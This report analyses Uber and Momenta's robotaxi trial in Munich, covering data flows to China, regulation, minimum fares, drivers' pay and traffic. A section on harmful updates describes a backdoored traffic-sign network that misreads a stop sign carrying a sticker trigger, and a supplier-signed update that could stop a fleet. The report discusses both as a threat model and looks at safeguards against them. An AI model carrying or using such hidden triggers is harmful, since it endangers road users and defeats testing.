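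A contract between two companies cannot bind the Chinese state. Encryption protects the footage only as long as nobody in China has the key, but engineers there could not watch or label the footage without decrypting it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, knows of no effective technical safeguard if the recipient needs readable data and the state's powers of access go too far. Momenta would therefore find it hard to justify sending unblurred street video to China for training.

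Momenta could avoid transferring recordings to China by training the model in Europe and sending only the adjusted network. That would fit its claim that every test kilometre in Germany improves all its products. Momenta's co-founder Huan Sun told S&P Global that the company can adapt to rules such as the GDPR and that its regional teams share the same engineering platforms. Neither statement shows whether those teams also share recordings.

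There is no public evidence that Momenta has given European recordings to Chinese authorities. The closest precedent is TikTok, which the Irish data protection authority fined €530 million in May 2025 because staff in China could access European users' data. TikTok had told the investigators that it did not store such data in China, then had to correct this. The authority did not find that the Chinese state had obtained the data. TikTok said it had never received a request for the data and appealed against the decision. A company's own description of its data flows can therefore be wrong, which is a good reason to ask Momenta for an independent audit.

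### How an update could disable or misdirect cars

The second worry is that a government could force the company that supplies the cars' software to send them a harmful update, since suppliers can usually change a car's software remotely. The simplest attack would stop the cars. A hundred robotaxis stopped at busy junctions during rush hour could block traffic in much of a city, including ambulances. Making the cars drive into people would be harder, because the attacker would also have to get past the safety layer and the car's own brake controls.

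An attacker could also train a neural network used for driving to misbehave when it detects a particular trigger. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues at New York University trained a network that recognised traffic signs normally, except that it mistook a stop sign with a small sticker for a speed limit sign. Engineers would not find such behaviour by reading the code, because it is spread over the network's adjustable numbers, and tests would reveal it only if they happened to include the trigger.

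Cars usually install only updates that carry the supplier's digital signature. This keeps out hackers but does not help if the supplier itself signs a harmful update. A better safeguard is for a second company to test and approve each version before the cars accept it. In Munich, Uber or a carmaker could do this. The companies have not disclosed who approves updates for the trial.

The safety driver is the best protection for now, as long as an update cannot disable the steering wheel and brake pedal. If the software stops a car, the safety driver can probably drive it away by hand, which a technical supervisor outside the car could not do. The risk would therefore increase when the safety drivers leave, and again as the fleet grows. The recordings, however, are as sensitive during the trial as they would be in a driverless service.

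There is good evidence that manufacturers can disable vehicles remotely. In 2025, Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong in a disused mine. It found that Yutong could access the bus's battery and power control through the mobile network and could in theory stop the bus, but could not steer it. In 2022, someone remotely locked farm machines made by the American company John Deere after Russian troops had taken them from a dealer in occupied Melitopol. No comparable case involving a Chinese carmaker is publicly known.

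### The American ban and the European rules

The US Department of Commerce issued its rule on connected cars in January 2025. From model year 2027, the rule bans new passenger cars with automated driving or connectivity software from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Most restrictions on connectivity hardware start with model year 2030. The ban applies without proof that a particular supplier has misused data or sabotaged a car, though the department can grant exceptions.

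The rule's part on driving software covers systems that can do all the driving, so it would apply to Momenta's robotaxis. It does not cover Level 2 assistance, although the part on connectivity may affect cars that have it. Four months after the rule, Uber and Momenta announced their agreement, which excludes the United States. They have not said whether the rule was the reason.

The EU does not appear to have a comparable ban in force. It requires carmakers to manage the risk of cyberattacks, including those that come through suppliers, and to protect software updates against tampering. These rules have applied to all new cars since July 2024, wherever the software comes from. They would force a careless supplier to improve, but they give an authority no clear grounds to reject a competent supplier whose government might pressure it.

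In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict suppliers from high-risk countries in critical sectors. The proposal needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

Germany can prohibit components from untrustworthy manufacturers in critical infrastructure. In 2024 the country's mobile network operators agreed with the government to remove parts made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. A few robotaxis in Munich are unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. The KBA could attach security conditions to a test permit, but the conditions of Momenta's permit are not public.

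### Momenta's reply and the case against restrictions

Momenta has answered these worries mainly by pointing to its ties to Germany. When it received its test permit, it cited its two offices there and its long partnerships with German carmakers. It also said that the German rules reward safety and capability, "wherever they come from". Its German subsidiary belongs to the German carmakers' association VDA, according to the Lobbyregister's *Momenta Europe GmbH* (2026). The entry's listed fields of interest do not include data protection or IT security.

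Momenta's partnerships with carmakers show that experienced engineers trust its product. But carmakers choose a supplier for its quality and price, and they cannot protect it from an order by the Chinese government. Momenta's ownership is also inconclusive. Gasgoo's *Momenta Launches Hong Kong IPO* lists as shareholders both Mercedes-Benz and SAIC, which belongs largely to the city of Shanghai.

Opponents of restrictions argue that a company's nationality is a poor measure of how safely it handles data. In 2024 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, showed that Volkswagen's software subsidiary had left data on about 800,000 electric cars accessible on the internet, including precise locations for many of them. Addressing that leak would have taken strict rules for every company rather than a ban on Chinese software. The Chinese government called the American plan discriminatory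 and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security.

There are also economic objections to a ban. German carmakers sell a large share of their cars in China and rely on Chinese software there, so they would suffer if China retaliated. A ban would also leave European cities with fewer suppliers, most of them American or Israeli, and make it easier for those suppliers to charge high prices.

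China has stricter rules for street recordings. Its 2021 rules classify video from outside a car as "important data" if it contains faces or number plates. Companies must store this data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. Beijing would find it hard to call a similar European rule discriminatory, especially if the rule also applied to Waymo.

Such a rule would address most of the worry about recordings without excluding Momenta, but it would do little about harmful updates. The lack of known sabotage is only weak reassurance, because a government capable of it would probably wait for a serious conflict. Even so, a ban would add little security for a few test cars with safety drivers. The case for a ban is stronger for large driverless fleets and for the assistance software that Momenta wants to sell to carmakers across Europe, which could reach far more cars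 than any robotaxi service in Munich.

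## What a driverless service would change for drivers, taxi firms and traffic

The Munich trial does not replace any drivers, because every car has one on board. Its free rides may take a few bookings from human drivers on the Uber app, but a fleet of 20 cars, the size used in the earlier estimates, would be less than 1% of the size of the city's rental-car fleet.

A driverless service with hundreds of cars would compete with people who drive for a living. In American cities with robotaxis, human drivers' trips per hour have fallen about twice as fast as in the country as a whole, though nobody has shown how much of the decline robotaxis caused. In Munich, the effect would also depend on whether the city can enforce minimum fares.

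### Who drives in Munich today

In Munich, Uber passes bookings to rental-car firms (Mietwagenunternehmen), which hold the licences, provide the cars and employ the drivers. *Vollzug des Personenbeförderungsgesetzes (PBefG)* (2026), a paper for the city council by Munich's public order department (Kreisverwaltungsreferat), reports about 2,200 of these cars, up from 400 in 2015. Over the same period, the number of taxis fell by 250 to roughly 3,000. These figures don't show how many people drive, because drivers share cars and many work part-time.

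A taxi firm has to keep its cars in service, accept every passenger in its area and charge the city's tariff. A rental-car firm has none of these duties, but its cars may not wait at taxi ranks or pick people up on the street, and they must return to base after each trip unless they have a new booking. Taxis pay 7% value-added tax on local trips, compared with 19% for rental cars.

Many rental-car firms have moved out of the city. In 2022 about a quarter of the rental cars working in Munich were based elsewhere, and by 2025 the share had risen to 77%. The department believes the firms want to escape its inspections.

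Of the 31 rental-car firms with employed drivers checked in 2023 and 2024, more than 90% had broken labour or social security law. Some of these checks followed a specific suspicion, so the share among all firms may be lower. But Munich's customs office, which enforces the minimum wage, also reports a very high rate of violations, and its caseload has roughly tripled.

Thomas Krause, a consultant who has audited such firms in other cities, explained to the mayor how the firms falsify their payrolls. They delete shifts, invent breaks or merge two drivers into one employee, and they list people who work more than full-time as marginal workers. A marginal job may pay at most €603 a month in 2026, which covers 43 hours at the minimum wage of €13.90. If a driver in such a job works 200 hours, the other 157 are unpaid or paid off the books.

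Low fares encourage this. Munich's taxi tariff is €5.90 plus €2.70 per kilometre, according to onvista's *München setzt Mindestpreise für Uber und Co. aus* (2026), and before July 2026 rides with Uber and its competitors were about 40% cheaper on average. At that discount, a six-kilometre trip would cost €13.26 instead of €22.10. After €2.12 in value-added tax and €3.98 in platform commission, which Krause puts at about 30%, the rental-car firm would keep €7.16.

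At two such trips an hour, the firm has about €14 to pay for the driver and the car. The driver alone costs almost €17 an hour at the minimum wage, including the employer's social insurance contributions. A firm that obeys the law therefore needs more trips, higher prices at busy times or subsidies from the platform. Krause says the platforms pay subsidies when they enter a market but cut them once the market is established.

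There is little reliable information on what the drivers earn. A motion on the council portal München Transparent says many need welfare benefits on top of their wages, but its source is a 2019 publication by the Böckler Foundation, which is close to the trade unions.

### The dispute over minimum fares

Taxi firms told the mayor in May 2025 that they saw no alternative to minimum fares for rental cars, but the rental-car firms rejected the idea. The council first tried to negotiate a range of prices with Uber, Bolt and FreeNow. The platforms did not want to follow the taxi tariff and said they had limited influence on wages because they were intermediaries, not employers. The department replied that the platforms set almost all prices and that the rental-car firms have no say in them.

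The city then imposed minimum fares by decree, meant to match the lowest fixed price taxis may offer. The minimum was €5.13 plus €2.43 per kilometre for the first seven kilometres and €2.25 for each further kilometre, according to Particle.news' *Munich Finalizes Minimum Fares for Uber and Bolt to Match Taxi Rates*. Trips booked at least an hour ahead were exempt. Particle.news dates the minimum fares from 1 July 2026, while Abendzeitung's *Münchner Mindestpreise* (2026) dates the higher prices from 4 July.

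In October, Munich's administrative court ruled in five urgent cases that the companies involved did not have to comply with the city's minimum-fare decree for the time being. It considered the decree probably unlawful because it also covered trips into and out of the city, for which Munich has no authority. The city stopped enforcing the minimum fares, and there appears to have been no public decision on an appeal since. The city may be able to introduce a narrower decree limited to trips within Munich. Mayor Dominik Krause still wants to protect drivers from wage dumping and taxis from ruinous competition.

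Uber had warned in April 2025 that minimum fares would make its rides 45% more expensive on average. The department wrongly concluded that Uber's prices were 45% below the minimum. A price that has to rise by 45% to reach the minimum is 31% below it. The gap is still large, and Uber is right that many passengers would pay considerably more.

Uber's rides sometimes cost more than taxis, however. On most of the city's test routes, rental cars were 18% to 35% cheaper than taxis, but on a short one they cost 3% more. When a train line fails or the weather turns bad, their prices can rise to several times the taxi fare. The department says this hurts people who depend on short trips to the doctor or the shops.

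Minimum fares are less certain to end the wage violations. In the example above, a minimum fare of €19.71 leaves the firm about €21 an hour after tax and commission. That covers the minimum wage but leaves only about €4.50 for the car. If higher prices also reduced the number of trips, the firm would again struggle to cover both.

Evidence from other cities is limited. Heidelberg has had minimum fares since August 2025. Firms there appear to comply, and applications for rental-car licences have fallen. Essen allows prices up to 7% below the taxi tariff but must make its rule more precise after a court ruling. Vienna has merged taxis and rental cars into a single trade.

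Minimum fares could also determine whether driverless cars are profitable. By the earlier cost estimate, a remotely supervised car would lose about €1.30 on a six-kilometre trip at a fare of €13.26 but make about €2.70 at the minimum fare. If robotaxis ran under a rental-car licence, the rule would presumably apply to them too. It would stop them from undercutting taxis but also make them more attractive to operate, which the city probably did not intend.

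### What happened to drivers in cities with robotaxis

Most of the American figures come from Gridwise, a company whose app helps drivers track their earnings. It compares cities where robotaxis operate with either the whole country or the rest of it. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* covers the earliest period, followed by a January report from Gridwise Analytics (2026) and then Gridwise's more recent *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. The two later reports cover Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and the first covers all but Atlanta.

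| Source | Period | Measure | Cities with robotaxis | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Rideshare Guy | July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay | −3.8% to −6.9% | +1.0% |
| Gridwise Analytics | 2024 to 2025 | Trips per hour | −5.32% | −2.56% |
| Gridwise | Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Platform's share of the fare | −17.6% | +6.9% |
| Gridwise | Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Bonus per trip | +186% | +41% |

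The gap in trips per hour is 2.76 percentage points, or about one trip in 36. That is a small loss for a single driver, but robotaxis were still a small part of the market. The decline was steepest in Los Angeles, at almost 10%.

In San Francisco, the change in drivers' pay depends on the measure and the period. Hourly pay was down 6.9% in July 2025, but in the spring of 2026 drivers earned 16% more per quarter than two years before. The median price for passengers stayed at $16.95, while the platform's median fee per trip fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Uber and Lyft may have taken a smaller share of fares to keep drivers while competing with Waymo. Drivers may also have worked longer hours, or those with low earnings may have quit, which would raise the average.

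Gridwise acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other influences. Having more than 800 million trips in its database at the time of the January report doesn't solve this problem, because Los Angeles and Phoenix differ from the rest of the country in many ways and the drivers who use an earnings app may not be typical.

Stronger evidence on cause and effect comes from Wuhan, one of the main cities for Baidu's Apollo Go. Researchers there used more than 200,000 daily observations of taxi drivers and their income. They estimated the short-run effect with a method called difference-in-differences:

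effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the average incomes of drivers exposed to robotaxis, before and after the robotaxis arrive. B₀ and B₁ are the same averages for a comparison group. Suppose the exposed drivers' income falls from 300 to 260 yuan a day and the comparison group's falls from 300 to 290. The estimated effect is −30 yuan a day, because the exposed drivers would presumably have lost 10 yuan anyway. The method works only if both groups' average incomes would have changed by the same amount without robotaxis.

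In Wuhan, robotaxis reduced taxi drivers' average daily income by 10.9%. A drop of the same size is unlikely in Munich. Apollo Go had hundreds of cars in Wuhan by 2024 and attracted passengers with fares far below those of taxis. A Munich service would start with fewer cars and, by the earlier estimate, would have little room to discount its fares.

The American price forecasts do not fit Munich well either. Gridwise Analytics cites an S&P Global projection that robotaxis will probably need prices near $1 a mile to become profitable at scale, compared with about $3.25 for human drivers. A price of $1 a mile is about €0.54 per kilometre, a third of the estimated cost of a remotely supervised car in Munich. S&P Global does not expect robotaxis to overtake human ride-hailing in the United States until about 2041.

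The effect on drivers also depends on employment law. Most American ride-hailing drivers are self-employed, so their hourly earnings fall when bookings become scarce. Munich's rental-car drivers are employees with a right to the minimum wage. A loss of bookings should lead to fewer shifts and jobs rather than lower hourly pay if their employers obey the law, but could lead to more unpaid hours if they don't.

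Taxi drivers may have some protection from robotaxis because, the city reports, spontaneous trips have declined and taxis increasingly do regular contract work, such as taking patients to treatment. Many patients need someone to ring the doorbell and help them into the car, which a driverless car cannot do. Rental-car drivers have less of this work and compete with the robotaxis for the same bookings on Uber's app.

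Uber would decide how to share out those bookings. If it gave robotaxis the most profitable trips during the day, human drivers would earn less and some would leave. There might then be too few drivers on a Friday night, when demand exceeds what the robotaxi fleet can serve. In a working paper described by UCLA Anderson Review, Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin warn that drivers could earn less and service could get worse if platforms handle the transition badly.

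Of the American cities, Austin and Atlanta have the arrangement closest to Munich's, because Uber offers Waymo's cars in its own app there. Drivers' hourly pay in Austin was down 5.3% in July 2025, but Austin was not among the three cities where Gridwise reported a decline in January 2026, so the drop may not have lasted.

### The jobs a robotaxi fleet creates

Leah Kaplan, who worked on a study at George Washington University, says that removing the driver splits the work into new roles. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) lists remote operation, customer support, maintenance and incident handling, but does not give the number of jobs per car.

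Under the cost estimate's assumptions, a car is in service for 5,000 hours a year and a full-time employee works 1,600, so each car needs about 3.1 drivers. A fleet of 100 cars would need about 313 drivers. With one technical supervisor for every ten cars, it would need about 31 supervisors instead.

In early 2026, Waymo told the US Senate that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. German law places greater demands on technical supervisors, so this ratio may not be possible in Munich.

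Charging, cleaning and repair add jobs at the depot, but Uber and Momenta have not disclosed how many people do this work for the trial. If 100 cars needed 50 full-time depot employees, which is only a guess, the fleet would employ 81 people in total, in place of 313 drivers. Not all of the depot jobs would be new, because drivers now clean and charge or refuel many of the cars themselves.

Few drivers have the technical qualification to become supervisors, though experienced ones could work as assistants. Depot jobs are open to more people, but there would not be enough for everyone who lost a job.

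### More traffic or less

A robotaxi also drives without passengers, to the next pickup, to a charger or to the depot. In the cost estimate, it has a paying passenger for 12 of every 20 kilometres, so a six-kilometre trip means ten kilometres of driving. The effect on traffic depends on how passengers would have travelled otherwise:

extra kilometres per trip = 10 − 10t − 6p

t is the share of passengers who would have taken a taxi or an Uber, which are assumed to drive empty just as much. p is the share who would have driven their own car. The rest would have used public transport, cycled, walked or stayed at home, and would have added no car traffic.

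If half the passengers switched from taxis and Uber and a fifth from their own cars, each trip would add 3.8 kilometres of driving. If they all switched from the underground, each trip would add ten. On these assumptions, no mix of passengers reduces traffic, and it stays the same only if every passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi or an Uber.

Shared rides can change this. If two people who would each have driven six kilometres in their own cars shared the whole trip, the robotaxi would drive ten kilometres, compared with twelve for the two cars. MOIA's vans in Hamburg offer shared rides, but the Munich trial offers ordinary Uber rides. Robotaxis could also free up parking spaces if people gave up their own cars, a benefit the formula does not count.

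A 2015 simulation of Lisbon by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, found a similarly wide range. It assumed that self-driving cars replaced all private car and bus trips. Car traffic rose by 6% if passengers shared rides and the underground kept running, and by 89% if they rode alone and there was no underground. The simulation is old, and no city will replace all its private cars soon, but it shows how much the effect on traffic depends on shared rides and public transport.

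University of Maryland researchers also warn, in Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026), that expanding robotaxi fleets could increase both congestion and waiting times. They did not study Munich, where the underground and suburban trains give people more alternatives than in most American cities. Good trains keep more people out of robotaxis, but each passenger who does switch is more likely to have given up a train ride, which adds car traffic.

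German law could increase empty driving because it requires rental cars to return to base between bookings. The city says rental cars regularly ignore this rule and wait on the streets for the next booking. A robotaxi under the same licence would presumably obey it, since its operator could hardly hide a violation recorded in the driving logs. The car might then drive back to a depot on the edge of the city even when parking nearby would cause less traffic. A depot close to the operating area, or permission to wait at fixed places, would avoid this.

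Munich wants public transport to account for 30% of all trips by 2030, and its mobility strategy aims to reduce car traffic. A few test cars make no measurable difference to either goal. To judge the effect of a large service, the city would need to know how many kilometres the cars drive empty and how their passengers travelled before. Uber and Momenta could calculate the empty kilometres from their logs and ask passengers how they used to travel, but they have not announced plans to publish either.

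### People who cannot drive

Robotaxis could help people who cannot drive because of their age, poor eyesight or an illness such as epilepsy. These people can already take a taxi, so the benefit depends on whether a robotaxi is cheaper or easier to get. Passengers who need no help may also prefer to travel without a driver. For now, the fixed stops reduce the benefit, because people who can't walk far may be unable to reach them.

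Munich set aside €300,000 in its 2020 budget for taxis that carry people seated in their wheelchairs, and added €150,000 in 2023. Taxi firms take part voluntarily. In January 2025 the association of Bavarian taxi and rental-car firms (Landesverband Bayerischer Taxi- und Mietwagenunternehmen) warned the council's party groups by letter that the scheme was in danger of failing (*Die flächendeckende Bereitstellung von Inklusionstaxen im Pflichtfahrtgebiet der Landeshauptstadt München*, 2025).

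A driverless service would not by itself improve access for wheelchair users. Someone has to put out the ramp and secure the wheelchair, unless the car can do both automatically. If robotaxis also took profitable trips from taxi firms, those firms would have less money for converted vehicles. The city could ask robotaxi operators to provide accessible cars or help pay for accessible taxis.

### What the local players want

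The taxi trade's main argument against Uber is that taxis have to accept unprofitable trips and need the profitable ones to pay for them, so a competitor that can choose its streets and passengers has an unfair advantage. The argument would apply equally to robotaxis, but it supports giving them similar duties rather than banning them. A driverless fleet would also remove one of the city's main complaints about the rental-car trade, which is that it underpays drivers.

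Trade unions do not appear to have taken a public position on the trial. Because they want secure jobs, they would probably ask for retraining and for collective agreements covering supervisors and depot staff. Employers can reply that many transport companies already struggle to find drivers, but this is a better argument for driverless buses than for robotaxis. The number of rental cars in Munich has grown more than fivefold since 2015, which does not suggest a shortage of people to drive them.

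Munich welcomes robotaxi companies as a boost to its reputation for technology, but it also wants fewer cars on its streets, and the two aims are difficult to combine. Supporters can argue that a reliable service would persuade some residents to sell their cars. The city would have to check this with data, because the service could also attract people who now take the tram.

Munich's public transport company is testing its own self-driving bus and does not seem to have commented on Uber's trial. A full bus uses far less road space per passenger than a robotaxi, so the company has good reason to focus on buses. On a quiet suburban street at night, however, a small car may be the better choice. Robotaxis would complement the trains if they took passengers to the nearest station, but would compete with them on trips along the underground line.

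Uber wants human drivers and robotaxis to work side by side on its platform. This could benefit everyone if robotaxis mainly served trips for which no driver was available. But Uber has not promised drivers a minimum number of bookings, and it could lose interest in human drivers once robotaxis became cheaper.

### Would people in Munich use it?

Surveys are a poor guide to how many people would ride. In Deloitte's 2018 survey of car consumers, 45% of Germans thought fully self-driving cars would not be safe, down from 72% a year earlier. Very few of them could have ridden in one between the two surveys, so the answers probably reflected news and general mood more than experience. The question was also about safety rather than willingness to ride, and the figures are old.

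More recent evidence from Hamburg, where MOIA has a long waiting list, shows that a trial can easily find volunteers in a large German city, but the list does not measure how many residents would refuse to ride. For Munich, the share of passengers who book a second ride would be more informative than the length of the interest list, but Uber has published neither figure.
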